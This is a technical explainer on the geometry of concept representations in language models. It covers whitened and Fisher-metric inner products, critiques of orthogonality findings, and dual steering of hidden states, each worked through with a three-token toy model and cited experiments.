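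Whitening the centred vectors, by multiplying each one by Σ^(−1/2), and then taking ordinary cosines gives the same result as step 5.

Step 4 limits the method to concepts that single tokens can express. Nguyen and Leng point out that no token makes "The earth is flat" untrue, and that "king" and "queen" differ in their first letter and their rank in a pack of cards as well as in gender.

Adding a displacement δ to a hidden state changes the logit of token y by δᵀγ(y). In the whitened geometry, the squared length of δ is δᵀΣδ, the variance of these changes across the vocabulary, and the cosine between two displacements is the correlation between the logit changes they cause. This inner product is also the Fisher metric on hidden states for a prediction that gives every token equal probability.

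Whitened cosines do not depend on the coordinates. A change of coordinates turns Σ into AΣAᵀ, and the shift b drops out when the mean is subtracted. The new inner product of two directions is

(Au)ᵀ(AΣAᵀ)⁻¹(Av) = uᵀAᵀA⁻ᵀΣ⁻¹A⁻¹Av = uᵀΣ⁻¹v.

In the three-token model, the mean of the unembedding vectors is zero and Σ⁻¹ has rows (2, −1) and (−1, 2). The inner product of γ1 and γ2 is −1 and each has squared length 2, so their cosine is −0.5. After the change of coordinates given by the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), Σ⁻¹ has rows (2, −3) and (−3, 6), and γ2 moves to (1, 1). The inner product, squared lengths and cosine are unchanged.

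Park and colleagues tested this inner product on 27 concepts in LLaMA-2 7B, using 4 to 63 token pairs for each. Most pairs of concepts were nearly orthogonal, and the exceptions were mainly related concepts, such as different verb endings or different pairs of languages. Whitening improved on the Euclidean inner product in both models they compared. In LLaMA-2, the Euclidean inner product made most separable concepts nearly orthogonal, but word frequency still overlapped with many of them. In Gemma-2B, the Euclidean inner product failed to separate the concepts.

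They also plotted the vocabulary's scores for gender and language to check that the two are uncorrelated. With M = Σ⁻¹, this repeats the earlier test, because the covariance of the two scores is γ_WᵀΣ⁻¹ΣΣ⁻¹γ_Z = γ_WᵀΣ⁻¹γ_Z, the inner product already measured.

### Why a small vocabulary always becomes a regular simplex

In the three-token model, γ1 and γ3 also have a whitened cosine of −0.5, and so do γ2 and γ3. Whitening has produced an equilateral triangle, as it would from any three points that do not lie on a line. More generally, it turns any d + 1 affinely independent points in d dimensions into a regular simplex, in which all points are the same distance apart. (Affinely independent means that the points do not fit into a flat space of fewer than d dimensions.)

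The dot products between whitened tokens are the entries of n·C(CᵀC)⁻¹Cᵀ, where C(CᵀC)⁻¹Cᵀ is the orthogonal projection onto the span of C's columns. Centring makes each column sum to zero, so when n = d + 1 the columns span the whole d-dimensional space of lists that sum to zero. That space is the same for every model. Each token therefore has squared length d, and each pair has dot product −1 and cosine −1/d, whatever the model learned.

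Real vocabularies are larger than this. LLaMA-2 has 32,000 tokens and a width of 4,096, so its whitened geometry does depend on its weights. But whitening still fixes the average. The squared entries of a projection matrix sum to its rank, so if the whitened tokens have equal lengths, the root mean square cosine between two of them is

√((n − d)/(d(n − 1))).

This value is 0.015 for LLaMA-2 and 0.022 for Gemma-2B, which has a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens and a width of 2,048. A model with random weights and the same vocabulary size and width would have the same value. Typical tokens are therefore nearly orthogonal after whitening regardless of what the model has learned, so only the pattern of exceptions can be informative.

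### Made-up concepts that pass the same test

Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues, in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, raised this objection against both the 2023 paper and its sequel, *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2024). The sequel gives each category, such as "animal", a vector in the whitened space. It predicts that the vector for "animal" is orthogonal to the vector from "animal" to "mammal", because making an output more animal-like should not make it more likely to be a mammal than a bird. Park, Choe and colleagues tested this prediction in Gemma-2B on 593 noun categories from WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy, and found cosines close to zero.

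Golechha and colleagues ran the original code on three other inputs.

- **Emotions.** They used six categories, including joy and sadness. One would expect words for joy to score negatively on the sadness axis, but the scores scattered around zero.
- **Nonsense.** They used five categories of about 100 unrelated words each, such as "toaster", "penguin" and "cactus". The plots showed the same orthogonality and the same simplex shapes as the plots for animals.
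- **Untrained vectors.** They replaced the unembedding matrix with random numbers, and the same patterns appeared.

They also proved that if the width d is at least the number of tokens, whitening can make all the token vectors exactly orthogonal, so that any made-up hierarchy satisfies the prediction. For example, if the parent category contains tokens a and b, the child contains only a, and whitening maps a and b to (1, 0) and (0, 1), then averaging gives (½, ½) for the parent. The step from parent to child is (½, −½), which is orthogonal to the parent vector. For vocabularies larger than d, they expect the same result up to errors of about 1/√d. They presented the control results as plots, which makes it hard to judge how close the made-up concepts came to the real ones.

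Park replied that vectors built from the critics' own word lists for joy and sadness have a cosine of 0.22, about ten times the typical chance value in Gemma-2B. The critics' plot had not used a vector for joy. The two vectors are therefore not orthogonal, but they don't point in opposite directions either. A positive cosine would make sense if both vectors contain a component shared by all words for emotions. In comments on an earlier version, *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*, the critics reported that the original team also argued that joy and sadness are causally separable, since some contexts make both words more likely. The critics remained worried about what this means for steering.

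Park agreed that the first version of the hierarchy paper lacked baselines, and the revised version added several.

| Unembedding vectors | Tokens used for each category | Cosine between parent and step to child |
|---|---|---|
| Real | All | Near 0 |
| Real, with a random category as parent | All | Far from 0 |
| Shuffled among tokens | All | Near 0 |
| Real | Separate 70% samples | Near 0 |
| Shuffled among tokens | Separate 70% samples | About −0.2 |

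The random parent rules out the explanation that the child's and parent's vectors are merely unrelated. If they were orthogonal and equal in length, the cosine in the last column would be −0.71, because the parent's vector is also part of the step. But the third row supports the critics, because a hierarchy of random words passes the original test as long as every child's tokens are a subset of its parent's.

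The 70 per cent samples break that subset relation. A child that contains half of its parent's tokens would then have a cosine of −0.24 if the tokens were unrelated and plain averages replaced the paper's estimator. This is close to the value for the shuffled vectors. The cosines for real categories stay near zero, which is a real property of the trained vectors. Presumably the tokens in a category share a large common component, so their average hardly depends on which ones are sampled. A commenter on the critics' earlier post found something similar. Random tokens from Gemma's vocabulary also formed simplices, but with corners closer to the centre than those of the animal categories.

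The orthogonality may still not reflect hierarchy itself. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) argues that it can arise from how often words appear together, with no mechanism specific to hierarchies. The paper reached similar conclusions for Gemma 2B with and without whitening, whereas Park and colleagues found that their own test fails in that model without whitening.

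### Looking beyond near-orthogonality

In *When Language Representations Interact*, Marinov, Sharma and colleagues (2026) computed whitened cosines for all 28 pairs of eight European languages in three models. They accept the objection that whitening in high dimensions can produce near-orthogonality, so they interpret only directions that clearly overlap. For example, directions that involve German overlap with the direction for capital letters, which fits the German practice of capitalising nouns.

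Some exceptions follow from arithmetic, though. If eight language vectors were orthogonal and equally long, English-to-French and English-to-German would still have a cosine of 0.5, because both subtract the vector for English. The informative pairs are those with no language in common. Marinov and colleagues also report that the four Germanic languages form a simplex-like shape, here a tetrahedron, but almost any four points in a high-dimensional space form one.

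A stricter test is whether whitening improves performance on a task. In *Concepts Whisper*, Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026) transferred concept vectors between languages by fitting a rotation, with and without whitening, in 17 models and four language pairs. Whitening beat the plain rotation in 50.3 per cent of comparisons. Whitening with the same covariance eigenvalues but random eigenvectors beat it in 51.0 per cent, so the specific directions that whitening stretches made no measurable difference.

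This evidence against the causal inner product may be weaker than it looks. Their formula multiplies vectors by Σ^(−1/2), which is correct for differences of unembedding vectors, but the concept vectors they describe are built from hidden states, whose displacements require Σ^(1/2).

Another of their results fits the theory better. In all 17 models, concept displacements leaned towards directions in which the unembedding vectors vary little, and in 13 of them they did so more strongly than random directions did. In the four models where they also examined concept differences between unembedding vectors, those differences leaned towards directions in which the unembedding vectors vary a lot. The conversion from readout to displacement, Σ⁻¹γ_W, predicts a shift of this kind because it divides the component along each eigenvector of Σ by its eigenvalue.

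### Choices that change the answer

"Whitened" can describe more than one inner product. The table shows the cosine between γ1 − γ3 and γ2 − γ3 in the three-token model under several choices, before and after the change of coordinates whose matrix has rows (1, 1) and (0, 1).

| Inner product | Original | New coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| Whitened, tokens weighted equally | 0.50 | 0.50 |
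| Whitened, weights 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Whitened equally, with seven unused tokens placed at γ3 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Whitened equally, after adding 0.1 × I to Σ | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Hidden-state covariance, equal to I in the original | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The cosine stays the same after the change of coordinates in four of the six rows, but these four cosines range from 0.11 to 0.82. Invariance is therefore only a minimum requirement, and choosing among invariant inner products requires a further argument.

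Park and colleagues weight all tokens equally, rather than by frequency, because separable concepts may be correlated in running text. For example, French texts might be disproportionately about men. Equal weighting means that a rare word fragment counts as much as "the". Acharya and colleagues found that concept displacements lean towards low-variance directions with either weighting, and somewhat more with frequency weights. But they measured where the displacements lie relative to the eigenvectors, and the cosines between concepts could still change with the weighting.

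**Unused tokens.** An unembedding matrix can contain rows for reserved tokens, or for tokens that almost never occur in training. If many of these rows are close together, they can stretch the covariance along one direction, as in the fourth row. The safest approach is to remove the reserved tokens' rows, compute the cosines with and without the rarest tokens, and report both.

Some implementations average γγᵀ without first subtracting the mean, as Acharya and colleagues do by default. The result then depends on the shift b. Subtracting the mean made little difference to their own measure.

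**Small eigenvalues.** Σ⁻¹ magnifies directions in which the unembedding vectors barely vary, so rounding errors in stored weights can have a large effect there. A common remedy is to add a ridge, a small multiple of the identity, to Σ. But a change of coordinates turns Σ into AΣAᵀ without changing the ridge, so the cosine is no longer invariant. Shrinkage estimators that pull a covariance towards the identity have the same problem. They are usually used to reduce sampling error, but Σ has none because it covers the entire vocabulary. Dropping eigenvalues that are exactly zero preserves invariance for directions within the remaining span, but dropping nonzero eigenvalues below some threshold does not.

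After whitening, shrinking a covariance toward the identity matrix gives equivalent results for every version of the same model, because the whitened versions differ only by a rotation and rotations leave the identity unchanged. Park and colleagues whiten first, then apply shrinkage to the covariance within each WordNet category, which has far fewer words than the model's width.

The correlation between two readouts across a set of texts is also invariant, but it uses the covariance of hidden states instead of unembedding vectors, and it measures whether the readouts vary together in those texts. The inner product Σ⁻¹ measures whether the displacement it assigns to one concept also changes the log-odds for the other. For example, a model could write French mostly in texts about men, so that the language and gender readouts correlate, even though some displacement changes the language alone.

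## Choosing an inner product from the model's output probabilities

Whitening gives every token in the vocabulary equal weight, but most contexts make only a few tokens plausible. After "She poured the milk into the", the odds of "cup" against "glass" matter far more than the odds between two implausible tokens. In their 2026 paper on softmax, Park and colleagues point out that a steering vector can hold some logit differences fixed and still change the probabilities, because the softmax depends on all the logits. They therefore treat two hidden states as close if the states lead to similar predictions, and derive the geometry from this definition of closeness.

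### From a difference in predictions to an inner product

Taking the logarithm of the softmax formula gives log P(y | λ) = λᵀγ(y) − ψ(λ). The function ψ(λ) = log Σ exp(λᵀγ(y)), the log-normaliser, is the logarithm of the denominator. Suppose that moving the hidden state from λ to λ + δ changes the prediction from p to q. The KL divergence averages log p(y) − log q(y) over tokens drawn from p:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(y)[ψ(λ + δ) − ψ(λ) − δᵀγ(y)]
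= ψ(λ + δ) − ψ(λ) − δᵀφ(λ),

where φ(λ) = Σ p(y)γ(y) is the average unembedding vector under the current prediction. This average is also the gradient of ψ, so ψ(λ) + δᵀφ(λ) is the height at λ + δ of the tangent to ψ at λ. The KL divergence is the gap between the two. Mathematicians call the gap between a convex function and its tangent a Bregman divergence.

For a small δ, the second derivatives of ψ determine the gap:

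KL(p‖q) ≈ ½ δᵀHδ, with H = Σ p(y)(γ(y) − φ)(γ(y) − φ)ᵀ.

H is the covariance of the unembedding vectors under the current prediction, Cov[γ | λ]. This is the Fisher metric, and it can serve as the matrix M of an inner product on displacements of hidden states. It is positive definite if the differences between unembedding vectors span the whole space.

The squared length δᵀHδ is the variance of the logit changes that δ causes, with each token weighted by its probability. Xu (2026), in *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, rewrites this variance as a sum over pairs of tokens, where each pair contributes p(y)p(z) times the squared change in its log-odds. If "cup" and "glass" each have probability ½, raising one logit by ε and lowering the other by ε gives a squared length of ε². The same change to two very unlikely tokens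 gives a squared length of almost zero, whereas whitening assigns both changes the same length.

Like whitened lengths, Fisher lengths do not depend on the coordinates. H becomes AHAᵀ, just as Σ became AΣAᵀ, and δ becomes A⁻ᵀδ, so A cancels in δᵀHδ.

*Information Geometry for the Working Information Theorist* (Mishra, Kumar and Wong, 2023) describes a stronger result, Chentsov's theorem, by which the Fisher metric is the only metric, up to overall scale, that stays the same whenever outcomes are replaced by a summary that loses no information about the parameters. For example, if eight tokens share one unembedding vector, their relative probabilities never change, so knowing which of the eight occurred gives no information about λ. Merging them into one outcome therefore leaves H unchanged. Whitening lacks this property, which is why placing seven unused tokens at γ3 changed a whitened cosine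 from 0.50 to 0.11 in the previous section.

The theorem does not show that the next-token distribution is the right thing to measure. KL divergence also does not account for how similar tokens are in meaning, so moving probability from "big" to "large" can produce as large a divergence as moving it from "big" to "small". Mishra and colleagues discuss alternatives based on optimal transport, which account for distances between outcomes, and advise choosing the geometry to suit the problem.

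### The Fisher metric in the three-token model

At λ = (2, 1), the three tokens have probabilities 0.727, 0.268 and 0.005. Their average unembedding vector is φ = (0.723, 0.263), and H has rows (0.210, −0.185) and (−0.185, 0.204). The eigenvalues of H are about 0.392 in roughly the direction (1, −1) and about 0.022 in roughly the direction (1, 1).

A displacement along (1, −1) raises the logit of token 1 and lowers the logit of token 2, so it changes the odds between the two plausible tokens. A displacement along (1, 1) raises both logits equally and lowers the logit of token 3, which already had almost no probability. Per unit of squared Euclidean length, the first displacement changes the prediction about 18 times as much as the second.

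That ratio depends on the coordinates because it is based on Euclidean length. After the change of coordinates with rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), the eigenvalues of H are 0.206 and 0.042. The eigenvalues of Σ⁻¹H, where Σ = Cov(γ) is the equally weighted covariance from the previous section, are 1.18 and 0.022 in any coordinates. They measure the effect of a displacement on this prediction relative to its effect on a uniform prediction.

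The quadratic formula is accurate only for small displacements. It gives a KL divergence of 0.392 for both δ = (1, −1) and δ = (−1, 1), but the true divergences are 0.273 and 0.460 respectively. *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (2026) notes that neither the quadratic approximation nor the true divergence is an upper bound on the other.

### Where whitening and the Fisher metric agree

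The two inner products coincide at λ = 0, where every logit is zero, the prediction is uniform, and H equals Σ. The whitened inner product on readouts, Σ⁻¹, is then the inverse of the Fisher metric. A model with RMSNorm does not normally produce this hidden state, because its final hidden states lie on an ellipsoid around the origin. The softmax temperature T divides every logit, so raising it brings a prediction closer to uniform. As T grows, T² times the KL divergence approaches ½δᵀΣδ.

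Researchers knew this connection from word embeddings. In *Natural Alpha Embeddings*, Volpi and Malagò (2019) derived the Fisher metric as the covariance of a model's output vectors and used it to define a cosine between words at a chosen reference distribution, such as the uniform one. This cosine equals the ordinary cosine when the metric is a multiple of the identity. They also transformed the word vectors. With 300-dimensional transformed vectors and the uniform reference, the Euclidean cosine matched human similarity judgements slightly better than the Fisher cosine on all five datasets they tabulated, so a geometry built from predictions does not necessarily match people's sense of similarity.

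The two inner products can differ considerably when the model's output distribution is not uniform. Xu compared them in ten language models from the Pythia, Llama and Qwen families, with up to 8 billion parameters. For each of 1,024 web documents, Xu took the final hidden state before RMSNorm's gain is applied and changed it within the 5 per cent of directions that the unembedding matrix amplifies least. As controls, Xu made random changes of the same Euclidean length. Xu folded the gain into the unembedding matrix, so Euclidean length here is the length that RMSNorm computes.

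In every model, changes in the least amplified directions moved the logits less than the random changes did, but altered the prediction several times as much on average. Relative to the squared whitened length, their effect on the prediction was larger than that of random changes in 83 to 93 per cent of documents. Their total effect was more uneven and was larger than that of random changes in only 47 to 68 per cent. This is probably because the most likely next tokens differ in these directions, while the vocabulary as a whole varies little in them. In support of this explanation, Xu found that the difference between the unembedding vectors of the two most likely tokens lies disproportionately in these directions, and that the excess disappears at high temperature.

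The choice of inner product also matters for compression. Removing the directions with the smallest singular values from the unembedding matrix increased the loss more than removing random directions. When Xu ranked the same directions by their expected effect on the prediction, removing the lowest-ranked 10 or 20 per cent increased the loss less than random removal in all ten models. The Fisher metric also reduces the influence of unused tokens. The padding rows in these models had a mean total probability below 3 × 10⁻⁷, so they contribute almost nothing to H but count fully in Σ.

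### No single angle between two concepts

H depends on the current prediction, so the angle between two fixed displacements changes with the context. The table shows this angle for (1, 0) and (0, 1) in the three-token model.

| Hidden state | Probabilities of tokens 1, 2 and 3 | Angle under H |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 60° |
| (2, 1) | 0.73, 0.27, 0.005 | 153° |
| (−1, −1) | 0.05, 0.05, 0.91 | 39° |

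The first displacement shifts probability toward token 1 and the second shifts it toward token 2, while both shift it away from token 3. Their effects are opposite when tokens 1 and 2 hold most of the probability, but similar when token 3 does, because both then mainly reduce token 3's probability.

A claim such as "gender and language are orthogonal" therefore has to specify a context. One can report how the cosine varies over a set of contexts, or average H over them to get a single matrix H̄. The average is still independent of the coordinates, but it depends on the choice of texts. It also differs from weighting the covariance of the unembedding vectors by token frequency. If the frequencies are the model's average predictions, then

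frequency-weighted covariance = H̄ + Cov(φ),

where Cov(φ) is the covariance of φ(λ) across contexts. Frequency weighting adds the variation between contexts to the variation among the plausible tokens within each one.

H can also be nearly singular. If only k tokens have appreciable probability, H has at most k − 1 eigenvalues that are not tiny. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (Picozzi, 2026) measured the eigenvalues after standardising the unembedding vectors to remove the dependence on their coordinates. In models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, the second to eightieth eigenvalues were roughly inversely proportional to their rank, so the eightieth was about one fortieth of the second. Angles between readouts use H⁻¹, which gives the most weight to directions where H has its smallest eigenvalues, so these angles are sensitive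 to tokens that the model almost never predicts in that context.

Measuring distances between whole predictions avoids having to choose a context at which to evaluate H. The Fisher–Rao distance between two distributions p and q over the vocabulary is 2 arccos Σ√(p(y)q(y)), the length of the shortest path between them under the Fisher metric. Picozzi computed these distances between the predictions for many contexts and checked whether different models ranked pairs of contexts in the same order. Across ten models, the average rank correlation was 0.88 for these distances, compared with 0.62 for distances between middle-layer vectors. Some agreement is expected because all the models learned to predict similar text. Unlike the middle-layer comparison, this one does not depend on the choice of coordinates.

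### Dual coordinates and two kinds of interpolation

The average unembedding vector φ(λ) also describes a prediction. When H is positive definite everywhere, each λ has a different φ, so either one determines the distribution. Park and colleagues call φ the dual coordinates. Under a change of coordinates, φ becomes Aφ + b, just as an unembedding vector does, so the difference between two values of φ is a covector, like a probe's weights. Because φ is an average of the unembedding vectors, it must lie within their convex hull, the smallest convex region that contains them all.

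The two descriptions give two ways to interpolate between a pair of contexts. Primal interpolation averages the hidden states, λ_t = (1 − t)λ₀ + tλ₁. Dual interpolation averages the dual coordinates, φ_t = (1 − t)φ₀ + tφ₁, and then finds the hidden state whose dual coordinates are φ_t. Both are equivariant, so neither requires an inner product.

Let tokens 1, 2 and 3 of the running example be "mother", "father" and "friend". The model strongly favours "father" at the hidden state (−1.5, 1.5) and "mother" at (1.5, −1.5), and it gives "friend" the same probability at both.

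| | "mother" | "father" | "friend" |
|---|---|---|---|
| First context | 0.04 | 0.79 | 0.18 |
| Primal midpoint | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Dual midpoint | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Second context | 0.79 | 0.04 | 0.18 |

Averaging two hidden states averages their logits, so the primal midpoint gives each token the geometric mean of its two probabilities, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. A token that is unlikely in either context stays relatively unlikely, and the probability of "friend", which is plausible in both contexts, nearly doubles. In this example, the dual midpoint is the ordinary average of the two distributions.

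Park and colleagues show that primal interpolation minimises the weighted sum of KL(p‖p₀) and KL(p‖p₁), while dual interpolation minimises the weighted sum of KL(p₀‖p) and KL(p₁‖p). The first sum heavily penalises a token that is likely under p but very unlikely under one endpoint, so the result resembles the intersection of the two predictions. The second penalises giving low probability to a token that is likely under either endpoint, so the result resembles their union. Park and colleagues found the same contrast in MetaCLIP-2, a model that matches captions to images. Between "a black dog" and "a white dog", the primal midpoint made a picture of a black-and-white dog much more likely than either caption did.

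They describe dual interpolation as a linear mixture of the two distributions. This description is exact in the three-token model, where every distribution with nonzero probabilities comes from some hidden state. In general, as Mishra and colleagues note, neither kind of interpolation equals the plain mixture (1 − t)p₀ + tp₁. A real model has far more tokens than dimensions, so usually no hidden state produces the mixture exactly. Dual interpolation instead gives the distribution with the smallest KL divergence from the mixture among those the softmax layer can produce.

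### Dual steering

Instead of adding a probe's weights β to the hidden state, which they call Euclidean steering, Park and colleagues add them to the dual coordinates, where covectors belong:

φ(λ_t) = φ(λ₀) + tβ.

This method is called dual steering. A small step δ changes φ by about Hδ, so the step that changes φ in the direction β is proportional to H⁻¹β, which is the conversion M⁻¹β with M = H. This conversion is consistent under every change of coordinates because it uses both the current prediction and the readout.

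Theorem 3.1 of the paper justifies this path. Suppose that σ(βᵀλ + b) is exactly the probability of the concept for every hidden state λ, and that the goal is to move the readout βᵀλ to some value c. Any hidden state that minimises KL(p₀‖p) among those with that readout, where p₀ is the original prediction, lies on the dual steering path. Minimising this divergence is equivalent to minimising ψ(λ) − λᵀφ(λ₀) subject to βᵀλ = c. The gradient of this function is φ(λ) − φ(λ₀). At a minimum, it has no component within the plane βᵀλ = c, so it must be a multiple of β.

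The theorem's second part concerns side effects. Group the tokens into pairs that differ only in the concept, such as "father" and "mother", and leave the rest, such as "friend", on their own. A distribution is concept-factorizable if every pair divides its probability between its two members in the same ratio. The off-target distribution ignores that division and records only the total probability of each pair and the probability of each remaining token. For two factorizable distributions,

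KL(p₀‖p) = m × KL(concept, before‖after) + KL(off-target, before‖after),

where m is the total probability of all pairs before steering. The first term is the same for every hidden state with βᵀλ = c, because they all give the concept the same probability. Minimising the total therefore minimises the change in the off-target distribution.

Euclidean steering along β = (1, −1) from the first context in the table follows the primal path. Halfway along this path, the probability of "friend" has risen from 0.18 to 0.33, although the aim was only to replace "father" with "mother". Dual steering adds tβ to φ, which raises the probability of "mother" by t, lowers that of "father" by t, and keeps "friend" at 0.18 throughout. With a single pair, every distribution is factorizable, so the theorem applies exactly.

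*FishBack* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) shows that, with many pairs, the condition holds exactly when all pairs have the same log-odds between their members. A text about a wedding dress might violate it by favouring "bride" over "groom" but not "aunt" over "uncle". If the condition and the probe were exact for every possible hidden state, each difference such as γ("mother") − γ("father") would have to equal β, which is stricter than the parallelism in the subspace form of the linear representation hypothesis. Park and colleagues acknowledge that factorization may fail in practice, but argue that the two methods still move probability between pairs and unrelated tokens in different ways.

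### Computing the path

Adding a large multiple of β to φ in one step could move φ outside the convex hull, where no hidden state corresponds to it. Dual steering therefore follows the path in small steps.

1. Compute the next-token probabilities at the current λ. For Gemma-3-4B, an open language model from Google with a vocabulary of about 262,000 tokens, Park and colleagues keep only the 20,000 most likely tokens.
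2. Solve (H + αI)v = β for v. They set α to 0.005 and use 20 iterations of the conjugate gradient method, which needs products of H with vectors but never the full matrix.
3. Move λ a fixed distance in the direction of v.
4. Repeat until the concept's probability reaches 0.9999.

The term αI keeps the equation solvable when H is nearly singular, but it also makes the computed path depend on the coordinates. H is often nearly singular. For example, if a context makes only "father" and "uncle" likely, H has almost no variance in the direction from "father" to "mother". The first steps then mostly spread probability over more tokens, before the path turns towards the intended change in φ.

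### How dual steering compares with adding the probe

Park and colleagues tested both methods on Gemma-3-4B with contexts from C4, a large web corpus. The concepts were three changes of verb form, such as "maintain" to "maintains", and a change from English to French. In MetaCLIP-2, images took the place of tokens, and the concepts included changes from one colour, animal or vegetable to another. At each level of the concept's probability, they measured side effects in three ways:

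- the total probability of all pairs, which should stay constant;
- the KL divergence between the off-target distributions before and after steering;
- the change in the ranking of off-target outcomes, computed as the change in one divided by the rank, weighted by each outcome's original probability.

Dual steering generally did better on all three. In one example, the context ended "what it costs US taxpayers to build and", and the aim was to change the next verb to the third person. Euclidean steering temporarily moved much of the probability to "to", while dual steering moved probability directly from words such as "maintain" and "operate" to "maintains" and "operates". In an image search steered from cats to dogs, Euclidean steering temporarily ranked a picture containing both animals first.

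Dual steering is designed to minimise something close to the second measure, so its advantage there is less surprising than its advantage in ranking. The researchers also selected language contexts in which the top three predictions were all on the same side of the concept and had a combined probability of at least 0.7, so the results may not carry over to contexts where the concept barely applies. All three measures assess a single prediction rather than the quality of longer generated text.

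Euclidean steering does about as well on the first two measures when the total probability of the pairs stays nearly constant along its path. In the three-token model, this happens when "friend" is very unlikely to begin with. Starting from λ = (0, 3), Euclidean steering raises the probability of "friend" only from 0.002 to 0.006 by the halfway point.

How β is computed also matters. Park and colleagues tried both the mean difference between hidden states and the mean difference between their dual coordinates. Euclidean steering often preserved the off-target distribution with the hidden-state difference but did worse with the dual-coordinate difference, as one would expect, since the first is a displacement and the second a covector. Even with the hidden-state difference, Euclidean steering could substantially change the ranking of off-target outcomes, and dual steering was still more reliable.

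Neither mean difference fully met the theorem's assumption about the probe. Both separated the two groups of test contexts well, but hidden states on the dual steering path usually gave the concept a lower probability than natural contexts with the same value of βᵀλ. So βᵀλ did not determine the concept's probability once steering had moved the hidden state away from those that real text produces. The tests also covered only the final hidden state. Researchers usually steer earlier layers, where Picozzi found a larger advantage for Fisher-based steps.

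## Extending the Fisher metric to earlier layers

At an earlier layer, the effect of a displacement on the prediction also depends on how the remaining layers transform it. Pulling the Fisher metric H back through those layers accounts for this and gives a different matrix for each layer and context.

### From the output back to an earlier layer

Let h be the residual vector at some layer and at the last position. Let f be the function that the remaining layers and the final normalisation compute from it, so that λ = f(h). The Jacobian J is the matrix of partial derivatives of λ with respect to h. A small displacement δ of h changes the final hidden state by about Jδ, so the quadratic formula for the KL divergence becomes

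KL ≈ ½ (Jδ)ᵀH(Jδ) = ½ δᵀGδ, with G = JᵀHJ.

Wang and colleagues call G the pullback Fisher metric and point out that it is also the generalised Gauss–Newton matrix, which optimisation researchers use to approximate the curvature of a loss. One can compute G one layer at a time. If K is the Jacobian of a single layer and M is the metric after that layer, the metric before it is KᵀMK.

Changing the coordinates of the final hidden state does not affect G. J becomes A⁻ᵀJ and H becomes AHAᵀ, so A cancels.

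At the earlier layer itself, the possible changes of coordinates include nonlinear ones. Replace h with g(h), where g is any smooth function with a smooth inverse, and let the later layers begin by undoing g. The predictions stay the same, although the network may no longer be a standard transformer. If P is the Jacobian of g at h, a small displacement δ becomes Pδ, J becomes JP⁻¹, and

(Pδ)ᵀ(P⁻ᵀGP⁻¹)(Pδ) = δᵀGδ.

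The length of a small displacement is therefore the same in any smooth coordinates. This does not hold for large displacements, because g can map a straight step to a curve.

### Directions that the later layers ignore

G is only positive semi-definite, so δᵀGδ is never negative but can be zero for a nonzero δ. This happens whenever J maps δ to zero. G is then not strictly an inner product, and the cosine between a zero-length direction and any other is undefined.

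In a model with LayerNorm, adding the same number to every coordinate of h at any layer does not affect the prediction. With RMSNorm, stretching the vector that leaves the last layer does not affect the prediction either, but stretching an earlier vector usually does. Wang and colleagues explain that the skip connection carries the change from stretching past the normalisation, and once a layer has added its update, that change no longer points along the vector.

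A direction with zero length has no first-order effect on the output distribution, but a step along it can still change the distribution. Suppose that h = (2, 0) and the later layers compute λ = (h₁, 1 + h₂²), which gives the hidden state (2, 1) of the three-token model. J is zero except for a 1 in its top left corner, so G is zero except for 0.210 in the same corner. The direction (0, 1) therefore has length zero. But adding (0, 1) to h moves λ to (2, 2), which makes tokens 1 and 2 equally likely. The KL divergence between the original and new distributions is 0.11, about what the quadratic formula gives for adding (1, 0) to h.

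### The least disruptive direction for a probe

A probe β on the final hidden state corresponds to the covector q = Jᵀβ at the earlier layer, because a small displacement δ changes the probe's reading by about qᵀδ. Wang and colleagues look for the displacement that changes the reading by a chosen amount ρ while changing the prediction as little as possible. Minimising ½δᵀGδ subject to qᵀδ = ρ gives

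δ = ρG⁺q / (qᵀG⁺q).

G⁺ is the pseudoinverse of G. It inverts G along eigenvectors with nonzero eigenvalues and maps the other eigenvectors to zero. At the output, J is the identity and this is a single step of dual steering.

If H is positive definite, adding a zero-length direction to δ changes neither the probe's reading nor the quadratic cost, so the solution is not unique. Using G⁺ gives the solution with the smallest Euclidean length, which depends on the coordinates. In the example above, β = (1, −1) gives q = (1, 0), and the formula returns a multiple of (1, 0). Suppose we change coordinates so that (1, 0) moves to (1, 1) and (0, 1) stays fixed. G and q are unchanged, so the formula still returns a multiple of (1, 0), although the original solution is now a multiple of (1, 1).

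Steering along q itself is the Euclidean choice. When G is invertible, its quadratic cost for the same change in the reading exceeds the minimum by a factor of

(qᵀGq)(qᵀG⁻¹q) / (qᵀq)².

This factor is 1 if q is an eigenvector of G. At the final hidden state of the three-token model, where G = H, the factor is 1.001 for the readout (1, −1) and 5.0 for the readout (1, 0). The Euclidean direction can therefore be nearly optimal for one concept and poor for another in the same context.

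### Computing the direction in a large model

At a width of 4,096, J has 16.8 million entries, and building it would take thousands of passes through the later layers at every step. Wang and colleagues avoid building J by computing only the products of G with vectors.

1. To get Jv, run the later layers on h + εv and on h − εv, with ε = 10⁻⁴, and divide the difference between the results by 2ε.
2. Multiply by H, using only the 1,000 most likely tokens and rescaling their probabilities to sum to one.
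3. Multiply the result by Jᵀ, which takes one backward pass.
4. Apply steps 1 to 3 to 70 random vectors to find the subspace where G is largest, and then to 70 basis vectors of that subspace. Diagonalise the resulting 70 × 70 matrix and keep the 50 largest eigenvalues with their eigenvectors.
5. Within this subspace, solve (G + αI)v = q, with α set to the median positive eigenvalue.
6. Take a small step, update the probabilities and q, and solve again with the same J. Repeat for 30 steps.

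Step 4 dominates the cost, at the equivalent of about 280 forward passes through the later layers. Each shortcut has its price.

| Approximation | Cost |
|---|---|
| Finite differences | An error proportional to ε²; 16-bit arithmetic is too coarse for such small changes |
| 1,000 tokens | The rank of G is at most 999, and directions that affect only the other tokens appear to be free |
| 50 eigenvectors | The solution loses directions with small eigenvalues |
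| Adding αI | The solution is biased and depends on the coordinates |
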